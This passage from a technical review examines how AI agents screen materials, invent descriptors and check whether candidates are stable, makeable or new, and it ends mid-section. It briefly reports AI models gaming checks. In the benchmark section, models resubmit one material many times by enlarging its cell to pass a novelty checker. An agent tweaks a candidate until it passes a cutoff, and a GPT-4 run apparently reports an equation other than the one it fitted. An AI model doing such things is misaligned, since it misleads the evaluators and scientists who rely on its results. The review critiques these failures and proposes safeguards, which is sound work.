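A shuffling test avoids having to estimate the effective number of independent tests. The agent randomly reassigns the property values among the materials, repeats its whole search, and records the best correlation it finds. After a few hundred shuffles, it can estimate how often chance alone produces a correlation as strong as the real one.

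Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, catches chance correlations only if the agent chooses the descriptors again each time. If it picks the best descriptor using all 30 materials and cross-validates afterwards, the test materials have already influenced the choice.

Agents must also compare candidates on the same kind of score. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a bug in another automated system, LLM-AutoSciLab, which compared some equations' scores on training data with other equations' scores on validation data. With only ten observations, the system favoured seven-variable equations, which had nearly enough freedom to fit every point. Ranking all the equations on the same validation data cut the error about ninefold.

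### An agent that designs its own descriptors

*Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (Cobelli and Sanvito, 2026) describes an agent, built at Trinity College Dublin, that invents descriptors from chemical formulas alone. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and had 50 attempts for each of two properties: the measured band gaps of 4,604 compounds and the Curie temperatures of 3,638 ferromagnets. A ferromagnet loses its magnetism above its Curie temperature. Using measured band gaps avoids the bias of gaps calculated with PBE.

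In each attempt, the agent wrote down its chemical reasoning, programmed the new descriptors and tested them in a random forest with fixed settings. It kept a change only if the cross-validation error fell. A separate validation set was used to choose the final version, and the agent had no access to the test set.

The strongest baseline combined the fraction of each element with Magpie, a standard set of averaged elemental properties. The table gives the average error on the test set.

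| Property | Best baseline | Agent's descriptors | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 0.407 eV | 0.352 eV | 14% |
| Curie temperature | 72.16 K | 67.13 K | 7% |

The gains are modest but probably real. They don't come from using more descriptors, since the final band-gap set has 243 and the baseline has 250. The largest improvement came when the agent added oxidation states and charge balance, which are chemically plausible predictors of band gaps. Still, an average error of 0.35 eV is large for a solar-cell screen that accepts gaps between 1 and 2 eV.

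In the band-gap run, the agent did not stop adding descriptors at a suitable point and accumulated more than 20,000. The cross-validation error kept falling slowly, but the validation error did not consistently improve, so Cobelli and Sanvito selected the version from the ninth attempt. When the agent tried to remove descriptors, the cross-validation error rose and it had to restore them under the rules. For Curie temperatures, the researchers told it to stay below 500 descriptors, and the selected set had 261. Some were redundant. For example, the fraction of iron appeared twice.

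Cobelli and Sanvito report one search per property and no test on held-out chemical families. The results are good evidence that an agent can improve on standard descriptors for compounds like those in its data, but weak evidence that it can do so for unfamiliar chemical families.

### Incomplete equations that fit well

A separate test set protects against chance correlations, but an incomplete formula can pass it if the test materials resemble the training materials. Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, built an agent that recalls or looks up an equation, fits it to data and judges the fit. It handled two textbook laws correctly, one for the strength of metals and one for the growth of cracks. It had more trouble with Kuhn's equation, which gives the energy gap of a chain-like molecule:

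Gap = (h² / 8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N)

Here N is the number of mobile electrons, L is the chain length, h is Planck's constant and m is the electron's mass. V₀, the gap of an infinitely long chain, is the only fitted parameter. The data were DFT gaps for helicenes, which are spiral molecules, with 6 to 16 benzene rings.

| Second half of the equation used | Where the agent got it | R² | Typical error |
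|---|---|---|---|
| N + V₀ in place of (N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N) | GPT-4, from memory | 0.9764 | 0.0303 eV |
| (N + 1) + V₀ | GPT-5, from memory | 0.9712 | 0.0334 eV |
| (N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N), which is correct | GPT-5, from a paper | 0.9770 | 0.0299 eV |

In each row, h²/8mL² multiplies N or N + 1. R² is the share of the variation that the equation explains, and the difference between 0.9764 and 0.9770 is far too small to identify the right equation. Alfred and Sundararaghavan conclude that fit statistics alone can't separate complete from incomplete equations when the missing terms are small.

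Data from outside the fitted range could distinguish them. Leaving out the 1/N term changes the gap by V₀/N. With V₀ at about 1.6 eV, that is only 0.03 eV for 50 mobile electrons, about the same as the scatter in the fit, but 0.8 eV for two. An agent that proposes a formula should therefore work out where the formula's predictions differ most from those of the alternatives and test them there.

One of the reported fits also looks wrong. When GPT-4 took the equation from the paper, it reported the same incomplete form that GPT-5 had recalled, but the fit gave an R² of 0.9764 instead of 0.9712. Fitting the same equation to the same data should give the same result. GPT-4's fitted V₀ exactly matches the value from the equation it had recalled itself, so the run may have fitted a different equation from the one it reported.

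GPT-4 and GPT-5 are old models, and newer ones would probably recall Kuhn's equation correctly. But a new descriptor has no textbook form to recall, and researchers would learn just as little about missing terms from its fit.

### Held-out families and baselines

To check whether a descriptor works on new chemistry, an agent can fit the model without one chemical family and then test it on that family. Choi and colleagues did this with eight families. They also tested the model on crystals with more atoms per unit cell than any in the training data, and compared their 50 descriptors with 18 that an expert had chosen. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of selected materials that are right) and recall (the share of right materials that the model selects).

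| Test materials | Descriptors written by language models | Descriptors chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.856 | 0.834 |
| Larger unit cells | 0.420 | 0.384 |
| Held-out families, average | 0.537 | 0.373 |

On familiar materials the two sets are almost equal, but the gap is much wider on new families, where the language models' set won in all eight. Even so, its score fell by more than a third. For larger cells, recall barely changed, from 0.855 to 0.839, so the low F1 implies a precision of only about 0.28. A shortlist of such crystals would keep most of the right materials but consist mainly of wrong ones. (All of these scores are estimates, because a crystal that nobody has reported may still be possible to make.)

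The comparison with the expert was not entirely even, because the most important of the 50 descriptors was the energy above the hull, whereas the expert chose from features of composition and structure. When Choi and colleagues predicted formation energies instead, they excluded such inputs, and the two sets had nearly identical errors on familiar materials, 0.130 and 0.131 eV/atom. The language models' set still did better on held-out families, with an R² of 0.564 compared with 0.474, so better inputs probably explain only part of its advantage. For ionic conductivity, 18 hand-chosen descriptors did better.

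Which group to hold out when testing a descriptor depends on how the screen will use it. The agent system in *MatHarness* (2026) tests its descriptors for catalysts by leaving out one adsorbed molecule at a time, which suits a screen that will include new molecules. If the screen will include new metals, the test should leave out metals instead.

A baseline shows how much of an agent's result a simpler method could have achieved. Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared Catalyst-Agent with random choices of both material and modification. For oxygen reduction, 41% of the agent's materials reached the target window, compared with 13% of the random ones. For nitrogen reduction, the agent's 33% was not clearly better than the 27% it reached when it modified randomly chosen materials.

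These percentages measure how well the agent finds surfaces whose descriptor values fall inside a window, not whether those surfaces make good catalysts. To test whether they do, the agent would have to compute the descriptor for catalysts with measured activities, both good and poor, and check that it separates the two groups.

### Recall among the best materials

A high correlation does not guarantee that a screen finds the best materials, because the correlation depends on all materials equally and the screen needs only the top few. In this invented example, ten materials have had both the descriptor and the costly property computed:

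| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by descriptor | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.84. But if the agent keeps the top three materials by descriptor, it gets B, D and E, and only B is among the true top three. That is a recall of 33%, barely above the 30% average from choosing three at random. Keeping four materials adds C and raises recall to 67%, and keeping five adds A and raises it to 100%. This descriptor is good at removing the worst half but not at identifying the best materials, so the agent should use it only as a coarse filter.

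In a real screen, nobody knows which materials are truly the best, because the agent never computes the property for the ones it rejects. It can estimate what it missed by running the full calculation on a random sample of the rejected materials. Suppose a screen of 10,000 materials keeps 200, of which 40 turn out to be good. The agent tests 100 of the 9,800 rejected materials and finds one good material. That suggests the screen rejected about 98 good materials, so recall is about 40 out of 138, or 29%.

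If a random sample of n contains no good materials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For a sample of 100, that allows 294 missed materials and a recall as low as 12%. For a sample of 1,000 with none, recall would be at least 58% at the same confidence. When that many full calculations would take too much computing time, the agent can sample more heavily just below the cutoff, where misses are most likely, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

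The agent can also check its screen, with almost no extra work, by testing whether known good materials pass it. This check covers only materials like those already known, and one simple rule can still remove a material that would have been among the best. Choi and colleagues used a stricter version of this test. They trained their model on data from 2022 and scored 334 crystals that were first reported experimentally between then and 2026. The model gave 94.6% of them a score above 0.5. A rule that accepts everything would have 100% recall, so a recall figure is useful only alongside the share of all materials that pass.

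### Cutoffs and criteria fixed in advance

Five materials passed in Catalyst-Agent's search for carbon dioxide catalysts, but only three would have passed if the minimum hydrogen adsorption energy had been 0.34 eV instead of 0.33 eV. The other two, Tl3La and In3Y, passed only after the agent had compressed the surface, by 5% and 8.5%, and their adsorption energies were then 0.3315 and 0.3335 eV.

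Those margins are much smaller than the error in the adsorption energies, which came from a machine-learning potential. DFT checks on two of the other materials differed from these values by 0.05 eV for hydrogen on Sn3Y and 0.12 eV for carbon monoxide on Sn3Sc. The second difference moved Sn3Sc out of its window. Tl3La and In3Y may be good catalysts, but passing is not evidence that they are better than materials that narrowly failed.

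Chandrasekhar and colleagues fixed the limits in advance, which is good practice, but the agent could still change the material until it passed. In the search for oxygen catalysts, CoGa2O4 started at 1.11 eV, just above the window of 0.9 to 1.1 eV. The agent called this binding too strong, although a high value means weak binding. It still reached the window by trying changes and checking the value each time: first a different surface element with compression, then compression alone, then stretching, which gave 1.06 eV.

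A sensitivity test takes little computing time because the agent already has the descriptor values. It can move each cutoff up and down by the likely error and report which candidates pass every time. Choi and colleagues also varied a cutoff when they tested whether crystals with high scores were more stable against small displacements of their atoms. They counted how often a displaced copy relaxed to an energy at least 0.02 eV/atom lower, and the order of the groups of crystals stayed the same when they changed this cutoff to 0.01 or 0.03 eV/atom.

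Before the agent sees any results, it should save the descriptor, the direction in which that descriptor should vary, the cutoff, the baseline and the number of modifications allowed per material. Whether the agent or a person should set these is a matter for human review. If the agent later has a good reason to change any of these, it can report the shortlist under both versions.

### Symmetry first, then ranking

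Some requirements are either met or not, and a descriptor is a poor way to test them. Altermagnetism is a recent example. In an altermagnet the atomic spins cancel, so the material has no overall magnetisation, yet electrons with opposite spins have different energies, depending on their direction of travel. The size of this difference, called the spin splitting, matters for electronic devices that use spin. The splitting can exist only if a rotation or mirror maps the atoms of one spin onto those of the other. If a shift or an inversion does so, the splitting is exactly zero.

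In *Large spin splitting metallic altermagnets from machine-learned design rules*, Sufyan, Marfoua and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 180 known magnets. The descriptors most strongly associated with a large splitting were a small unit cell and large magnetic moments. The researchers then tested 307 structures from a family of compounds with four atoms per cell. Of these, 169 passed the symmetry test, and two independent programs gave the same result for every one. DFT confirmed 154 of these as metallic altermagnets, and in 16 the altermagnetic order was the most stable one tested or practically as stable.

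Symmetry should be tested first because the other 138 structures have the same small cells and the same kinds of magnetic atoms, but their splitting is zero. A model based on cell size and atom type could therefore rank them highly. Many formulas also appear in both groups with the atoms arranged differently, and no descriptor based on the formula alone could distinguish those structures.

The ranking model has some of the weaknesses described above. Its cross-validated R² was 0.7 overall but only 0.368 for the 14 materials of interest, those with a splitting above 0.3 eV. The researchers also used the full data set to cut 223 descriptors to 50 before cross-validation, which probably made both figures somewhat too high.

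They say the new compounds confirm that both design rules also hold for another family. All 16 do have splittings above 0.4 eV, which is impressive given that only 14 of the 180 training materials exceeded 0.3 eV. But every compound in the new family has a small cell, so the screen could not test whether small cells are better than large ones. A fairer test would add a family with large cells and similar magnetic atoms.

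They compared the candidates with CrSb, a well-studied altermagnet. Six had a larger splitting than the 1.43 eV they calculated for CrSb with the same settings, but only two exceeded the 1.87 eV listed for CrSb in the training data. They were right to use 1.43 eV as the cutoff because the candidates' values came from the same procedure.

*Machine-learning-accelerated discovery of synthesizable high-temperature altermagnets with giant spin splitting* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to rank individual compounds after the symmetry test. Energy comparisons and symmetry analysis cut 8,640 compounds to 1,347, and the model then predicted their spin splittings with an average error of 0.17 eV. It predicted splittings above 1.5 eV for 34 of the 51 compounds within 0.1 eV/atom of the convex hull. The model was more accurate for compounds near the hull, the ones most worth making. All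 the compounds share one structure type, so the model's accuracy for other types is unknown.

A symmetry test can still give the wrong answer if the assumed magnetic order is wrong. Jiang and colleagues say that other groups had already reported four of their 34 candidates, including KV2Se2O. The symmetry analysis of KV2Se2O was correct for the order it assumed, but Sufyan and colleagues note that later neutron measurements found a different order inside the crystal, which casts doubt on whether it is an altermagnet in bulk.

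## Checking whether a selected candidate can exist and is new

A screen normally shows only that one ordered arrangement of atoms has a low computed energy compared with the other phases in a database. An agent's final report may claim more, describing its best candidate as stable, synthesisable or new. It takes further checks to find out whether the material can be made and whether anybody has already made it.

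### What a low energy above the hull leaves open

A compound can appear stable simply because a competing phase is missing from the database, as in the earlier example of AB. This is most likely for little-studied combinations of elements. Adding a phase can lower the hull but cannot raise it, so a structure's energy above the hull cannot decrease as researchers compute more competing phases.

A compound can also look stable because the calculated energies of competing compounds are wrong. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make La5Mn5O16, which was on the computed hull, but every attempt gave LaMnO3 instead. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that DFT places LaMnO3 120 meV/atom above the hull, although chemists have often made it. With a realistic energy for LaMnO3, La5Mn5O16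 would no longer appear stable. The A-Lab also failed to make YbMoO4, probably because a poor ytterbium pseudopotential made the competing oxide Yb2O3 look less stable than it is.

Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery*, a benchmark for machine-learning models that predict stability, showed that even a model with small average errors can label many unstable compounds as stable, because most materials lie close to the stability cutoff of zero energy above the convex hull.

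Databases also build the hull from ordered crystals, in which each site holds one element. At high temperature, two elements may mix at random on the same sites, because the many possible arrangements give the mixture a higher entropy. For each shared site, random mixing lowers the free energy by

Free energy gain = −kT Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and xᵢ is the share of element i. For two elements in equal parts at 1,000 °C, the gain is 76 meV per shared site. In Hf2MoIr, molybdenum and iridium occupy half of the sites, so mixing them would gain 38 meV/atom. The disordered crystal would therefore be more stable at that temperature if its energy were less than 38 meV/atom above that of the ordered one. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compound was made at the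 University of Florida and held at 1,000 °C for a week, and that the molybdenum and iridium were still mixed afterward.

Even an ordered structure with a low energy may be unstable, so an agent should check it for imaginary vibrational frequencies. If it has one, the value in the database is for an arrangement of atoms that would distort into a different one. The check can also reject real materials, because some high-temperature phases, such as body-centred cubic zirconium, have imaginary frequencies when computed at absolute zero.

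Finally, the hull gives no information about how to make a compound. The A-Lab made most of its targets, but only 30% of its 353 recipes produced the target. For CaFe2P2O9, some starting powders first reacted to form FePO4 and Ca3(PO4)2. Turning those into the target would release only 8 meV/atom, so the reaction stalled. A route through a different intermediate released 77 meV/atom in the last step and raised the yield by about 70%. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets that the laboratory never obtained.

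A structure above the hull can also form. The known structure of YCoSi is 32 meV/atom higher in energy than the predicted one, but it is the one the Florida group obtained. Both structures passed the vibration check, so neither that check nor the energy would have identified the one that formed.

### Databases that disagree about the same compound

Di Gianluca and colleagues looked up their targets in OQMD, the Materials Project and Alexandria. For each target, they took the energy of the lowest-energy structure at that composition and subtracted the energy of the hull formed by all other compositions. The table gives some of their values in meV/atom, with negative values for compounds below the hull.

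| Compound | OQMD | Alexandria | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti2Pt8Ge | −3.9 | +103.0 | A platinum-rich phase and something unidentified |
| Ti2Pt8Si | −4.8 | +90.4 | TiPt5Si and a platinum-rich phase |
| PtNiGe2 | −5.8 | +17.9 | A disordered version |
| Hf2MoIr | −12.0 | +3.7 | A disordered version |
| TiPt5Ge | −18.8 | −34.0 | Platinum and a platinum germanide |
| GdPt2Ge | −32.5 | −25.4 | The compound, in Alexandria's structure |

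Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 lie below the hull in one and above it in another. An agent that queries only one database would miss this disagreement. For the first two compounds in the table, OQMD and Alexandria have the same competing phases but different lowest-energy structures for the target. The results differ by about 100 meV/atom, so at least one value for each compound must be wrong.

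Whether a candidate is predicted to be stable also depends on the functional. The group selected three of its targets because they lie on an Alexandria hull computed with PBEsol, a variant of PBE. They lie 23 to 28 meV/atom above the PBE hull. One of the three, ScCrC2, formed almost pure, and the other two did not form.

Agreement between databases is only weak evidence that a candidate can exist. TiPt5Ge is below the convex hull in both databases but did not form. For GdPt2Ge, the two databases agree that the compound is stable but list different structures, and the sample did not contain the one in OQMD. An agent should therefore compare the structures as well as the energies.

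### The Florida experiment

The Florida group tried to make 34 compounds of three elements each, all listed on or near a database hull. It drew them from three lists, each based on a rough idea of what might raise the chance of success:

- List A had compounds within 100 meV/atom of the hull in systems where nobody had reported a compound of all three elements.
- List B had compounds on the OQMD hull in systems with exactly one such reported compound, where the group expected the hull to be more reliable.
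- List C had compounds on Alexandria's PBEsol hull that a model predicted to be ordered.

The model for List C is a neural network that other researchers trained on known compounds. It takes only the chemical formula as input and estimates the probability that two or more elements share a site, but it cannot identify which ones.

The researchers made each compound by melting its elements together with an electric arc, several times for 15 to 30 seconds. They chose this method because it is quick and inexpensive. They then measured how each sample scattered X-rays and used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated diffraction pattern fits the measured one. An ordered crystal usually has a larger repeating cell than its disordered version, which adds peaks to the pattern, so the researchers fitted ordered and disordered models to every sample. Claude, Anthropic's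 AI model, helped write the analysis code and ran refinements on instruction, but the researchers chose the final structural models.

| What the sample contained | Targets |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database places on the hull | 6 |
| A different ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid solution | 1 |
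| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Phases that the group could not identify, without the predicted structure | 4 |

Four of the ordered structures had never been reported. GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si are new compounds, and each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after a week at 1,000 °C. YCoSi3 is less clearly new, because a 1974 study had listed the composition without a structure, and the structure that formed was not the predicted one. Three of the other four that formed were already known, and the fourth, YAl3Cu2, has a new composition but a structure type already known for the same three elements.

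Three of 34 predictions met the group's strict standard, which requires a previously unreported compound with the predicted ordered structure. The group counted three others, Al8FeCo7, Al4FeCo3 and Al2MnAu6, as disordered, but the data were inconclusive and any of them could have the predicted structure. In the first two, iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that the strongest sign of ordering would have at most 0.04% of the main peak's intensity.

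None of the 10 targets on List A formed, compared with 3 of 16 on List B and 5 of 8 on List C. The high rate for List C is partly misleading because three of its five successes were the known compounds.

Di Gianluca and colleagues propose three filters that need no new DFT calculations: a predicted disorder probability below 0.2, an energy below the OQMD hull, and no imaginary frequencies according to a machine-learning potential. Eleven of the 34 targets pass all three. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. Each filter seems to help. None of the 14 targets with a disorder probability above 0.5 formed, and 9 of them produced the disordered version instead. For eight targets, every structure below the hull had imaginary frequencies. None of these targets formed, although some had a very low disorder probability.

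A result of 8 out of 11 is encouraging, but the group worked out the combination of filters after seeing the outcomes, so it will probably do worse on new targets. The result is also sensitive to the disorder cutoff. ZrPt5Si, one of the three new compounds, has a disorder probability that rounds to 0.20, so a limit of 0.19 would have rejected it. The disorder model may also work better on known compounds, because it was trained on compounds that people had already made. Excluding the three known compounds, 5 of 8 formed. A fair test would be to keep the filters unchanged and melt another few dozen compounds, including some that the filters reject.

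### A family where 15 of 16 predictions formed

Prediction can work far better than this. Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast their results with a 2015 study by Gautier and colleagues, who considered only compounds with one atom each of three elements and 18 valence electrons per formula unit. There were 483 such compositions, 400 of them unreported. For each system, Gautier and colleagues computed the reported phases and hypothetical ones modelled on similar compounds. They tried to make 16 of the compounds calculated to be stable, also by arc melting, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure.

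The family of compounds probably mattered more than computing a separate hull for each system. Chemists already had a good sense of which 18-electron compounds are stable, so the set of competing structures was less likely to have gaps. Separate hulls cannot fully explain the result, because another group did much the same for sulfides and selenides, and none of its 15 candidates formed.

The margins were also larger. The six purest products were at least 130 meV/atom below their competitors, about five times the median for the eight Florida targets that formed. An error of tens of meV/atom would not change whether a compound with that margin is predicted to be stable, but it easily could for La5Al3Co2, which OQMD places 0.7 meV/atom below the hull and which did not form. Ten of the 15 successful compounds also have a disorder probability below 0.2. The label "on the hull" doesn't show how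 large the margin is, so an agent should report the margin too.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known test of database predictions led to a dispute about what counts as success. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (the paper's original title) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, which listed them as theoretical. They were at most 10 meV/atom above the hull. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other models analyzed the diffraction patterns, and an automated Rietveld refinement confirmed the phases. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm suggested another recipe.

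In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes. In 18, the fit was too poor to support any conclusion. In 8, the structure used for the fit was not the predicted one. In 24, there was no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known. Another problem was that 3 were known compounds.

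Mg3NiO4 is a clear example. The Materials Project predicted a crystal with magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which would give an extra diffraction peak at about 21°, but that peak was missing. The measured cell length, 4.203 Å, was about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide (4.214 Å) to that of nickel oxide (4.172 Å), as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms per nickel atom. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

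Other cases were harder to settle. The predicted Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 would have a diffraction pattern almost identical to that of a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow, so X-ray diffraction alone could not show that the A-Lab had made the ordered form. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known compound is the better explanation in such cases. They had to reconstruct the data from published plots, which limits their own fits, and they do not call those fits definitive.

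The A-Lab team rechecked the patterns by hand and published a correction in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues state that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called 4 inconclusive, so the confirmed success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and "inorganic" has replaced "novel" in the paper's title.

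The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. It counts a synthesis as successful if the product is either the ordered target or a partially disordered version of it. By that definition, the random Mg–Ni oxide is a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a known material. Clarifying the definition resolves much of the dispute, but not the disagreement over the fits. The critics considered half of the 36 fits meaningless, while the team found only four cases inconclusive.

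The definition of success can greatly change the success rate. If the Florida group had counted disordered versions of its targets, whether or not anyone had reported them, it would have had about 16 successes out of 34 instead of 3. The A-Lab's 63% is reasonable evidence that a robotic laboratory can make compounds close to its targets, but not that 63% of predicted new materials are real.

The issue matters more as laboratories automate the interpretation of results. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now has an AI agent that does this and proposes the next experiments. If such an agent mistakes a disordered product for the ordered target, it will stop looking for a recipe for the target.

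### TaCr2O6 and the limits of novelty checks

A similar mistake can happen before synthesis, when a program compares a candidate with known structures. Microsoft's generative model MatterGen proposes new crystal structures instead of searching a list. Its developers synthesized one of its proposals, TaCr2O6, and reported that the sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the sample matches a disordered tantalum–chromium oxide first reported in 1971. The known compound has equal amounts of the two metals, whereas TaCr2O6 has twice as much chromium as tantalum. When Juelsholt refitted the published diffraction data, the sample's composition fell between the two, at 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, with a chromium oxide impurity of about 10% by weight. The original fit had treated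 the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, and he notes that settling the composition might require a new measurement.

MatterGen's developers checked for novelty against reference data that included the known oxide, but the check missed it. In the prediction, each metal had its own sites and the cell was three times as long, so the prediction looked like a different crystal even though the atoms sit in practically the same places.

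Convention partly determines whether a new composition in a known series counts as a new material. Juelsholt would accept one as new if the series itself was unexpected or the exact composition gave much better properties. The MatterGen sample met neither condition, and its measured resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, lower than the 181 reported for the known oxide.

An agent could catch such cases by assigning one label to all the metals that might mix, reducing the crystal to its smallest repeating cell, and searching for known compounds of those elements with that structure. TaCr2O6 would become a metal dioxide with the common rutile structure, and the search would find the known oxide. Mg3NiO4 would reduce to the rock salt structure. A match is a reason to look for evidence of ordering. It does not prove that the candidate is already known, because some real compounds differ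 from known ones only in how their atoms are ordered.

Database labels are also not enough to show that a compound is new. The Materials Project labels YSnCu, one of the known compounds in the Florida experiment, as theoretical, but it is in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main collection of experimentally determined inorganic structures. The group found the papers on all three known compounds only in a more thorough literature search after it had chosen its targets.

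### Computed discoveries without a recipe

Language models can now propose candidate materials much faster than anyone can make them. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, AI models search for new materials that insulate electrically but conduct heat well. Chip makers would like such materials for stacking memory on top of processors. A successful candidate needs a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, a dielectric constant below 10, a minimum stiffness and no imaginary frequencies.

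Seven models found more than 500 materials that met the computed criteria. The models also had to write a recipe for growing each one as a thin film. A language model graded the recipes against rules written by experts in the field, who also checked its grading. Only one recipe was plausible enough for a reviewer to attempt.

| Model | New materials submitted | Reviewer would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
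|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% (one recipe) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 96% | 4% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The most common fault was that the recipe had no reasonable way to form the intended phase. The other materials may still be possible to make, because a good chemist might find a route the model missed, and newer models may write better recipes. The company has said it is trying to make the one plausible material but has not reported a result. The criteria also set no limit on energy above the hull, so some candidates may be far from stable.

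The benchmark also exposed a weak novelty check. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by repeating its unit cell to make larger cells, and the checker accepted these as new. Claude Opus 5 did this 10 times in one run. Reducing every structure to its smallest cell before comparing them would have prevented this.

Large collections of predicted crystals have the same gap between a computed structure and a useful material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Cheetham and Seshadri's critique of GNoME, Google DeepMind's set of predicted crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that its candidates were simultaneously new, credible and useful.

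### A checklist for "stable", "makeable" and "new"

An agent should use each of these words only after it has the evidence for it. Before it calls a candidate *stable*, it should:

- compute the margin against all other compositions, with compatible settings and competing phases from at least two databases
- report that margin next to the likely error, and mention any database that disagrees
- check for imaginary frequencies
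- estimate the chance of disorder and, if it is high, compare the ordered crystal with disordered versions
- write "predicted stable at absolute zero" unless it has also calculated the effect of temperature

Before it calls a candidate *makeable*, it should:

- find a published synthesis of a close relative, or write a full route with starting materials, temperatures and likely intermediates
- check that each step releases enough energy to keep the reaction going
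- have someone who makes this type of material judge whether the route is worth trying

Before it calls a candidate *new*, it should:

- reduce the structure to its smallest cell and search again with the metals that might mix given the same label
- search the literature for the composition and its near neighbours, including disordered compounds, and save the date and search terms
- state exactly what differs from the closest known material: the elements, the composition, the structure or only the ordering

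If a laboratory makes the candidate, the predicted structure should fit the measured diffraction pattern better than the disordered version or any mixture of known phases does. If X-ray diffraction cannot distinguish between them, the report should list the result as unresolved until another method can.

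## Records that let others audit and repeat a screen

Readers cannot tell from an agent's final report alone whether the agent carried out the checks described so far. To find out, they need provenance, the record of which inputs, programs and decisions produced a result. Readers can use it to trace a number to its source, rerun the calculations or rerun the agent's decisions. Each use requires different information, so a record that is sufficient for one may be useless for another.

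### Three kinds of reproducibility

*Tracing a number* means following it from the report back to an output file, and from there to the input files and the crystal structure. This doesn't require rerunning any calculations, so a reader can do it years later, even if the original computer no longer exists, as long as someone kept the files and the links between them.

*Rerunning the calculations* requires complete input files, the structure, the pseudopotentials and the right version of the program. DFT suits this well because the same input in the same computing environment gives exactly the same result, as Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* Many groups therefore package their programs and libraries in a container, a portable copy of the environment. However, a container does not identify the parameters a workflow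 used or the branches it took, as Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*. Results can also differ slightly on other graphics processors, so agreement within a tolerance is a more realistic requirement.

*Rerunning the decisions* means giving the agent the same request and getting the same choices. This is the hardest of the three. A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one at random, with probability

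P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for token i, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Suppose an agent is choosing between two functionals and scores PBE at 5 and PBEsol at 4. At T = 1 it picks PBE 73% of the time, so about one run in four continues with PBEsol.

At T = 0 the model always takes the highest score, but its answers can still vary. Computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on how the hardware divides the work. If two scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* measured this with a small open model that extracted calculation settings from 69 papers at T = 0. The graphics card could not hold the whole model, and the share that ran on it varied each time the model was loaded.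 For four papers, the model returned nothing in at least one of three passes but found settings in another. On a card that held the entire model, three passes gave identical output.

Few groups have that much control, because most agents use commercial models that run on the provider's computers. The provider can update or withdraw a model, so the name in a paper may later refer to a different model or to one that is no longer available. Small differences also build up over a run, just as errors do. If an agent makes the same choice 99% of the time at each of 45 steps, it repeats the whole sequence only 64% of the time.

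If the log holds every tool call with its arguments, an auditor can use a script to repeat the calls in the same order without rerunning the agent. The auditor can then check the results of the agent's choices, but not how likely the agent was to make them.

### What papers leave out

The usual record of a calculation is the methods section of a paper. The specialists on Huang and colleagues' team say that DFT papers rarely include raw input files or list every parameter, because authors assume readers know the standard ones.

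AutoMat, a benchmark from Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, tests how well agents can reproduce results from such records. It contains 85 claims from 10 papers in computational materials science. The agent receives a claim, the paper and sometimes code or data, and has up to 72 hours to reproduce the result. A second agent then compares the attempt with a hidden procedure that experts wrote, and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as a success.

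The best set-up, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims. The weakest, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, succeeded on 23%. The results depended heavily on what the agent received:

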